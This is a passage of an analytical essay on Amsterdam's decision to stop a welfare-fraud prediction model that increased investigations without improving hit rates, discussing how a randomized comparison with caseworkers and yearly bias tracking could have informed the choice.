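The decision was still reasonable on the evidence available. The model was expected to reduce investigations but increased them, and it hardly improved how often they found something. A tool about as biased as the old method and no more accurate offers little benefit to justify its cost. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of people wrongly flagged, but nobody knew how it would have affected the hit rate or the gaps between groups. The previous correction had looked successful on old applications but failed on new ones, so another adjustment would have needed another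 live trial, with more applicants facing home visits for no reason.

It is unclear whether the city needlessly stopped a useful system, because the answer depends on a version that nobody tested. The model screened every application, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. The pilot could have come closer to an answer by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers and having investigators also check a sample of those that neither the model nor the caseworkers had flagged. The city would then have known which method wrongly investigated more people, and whether the gap between men and women was larger with the model or with caseworkers. That would have given it a reason to choose one over the other beyond the model's disappointing results.

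The critic is right that the caseworkers' bias deserved as much attention as the model's. Amsterdam learned about it only because it had to measure its staff to judge the software. The city could keep measuring it without an algorithm by recording each year how many investigations of women, men, parents and foreigners found nothing wrong. This would cost much less than a new model and set a fair standard for the next proposed model to beat.
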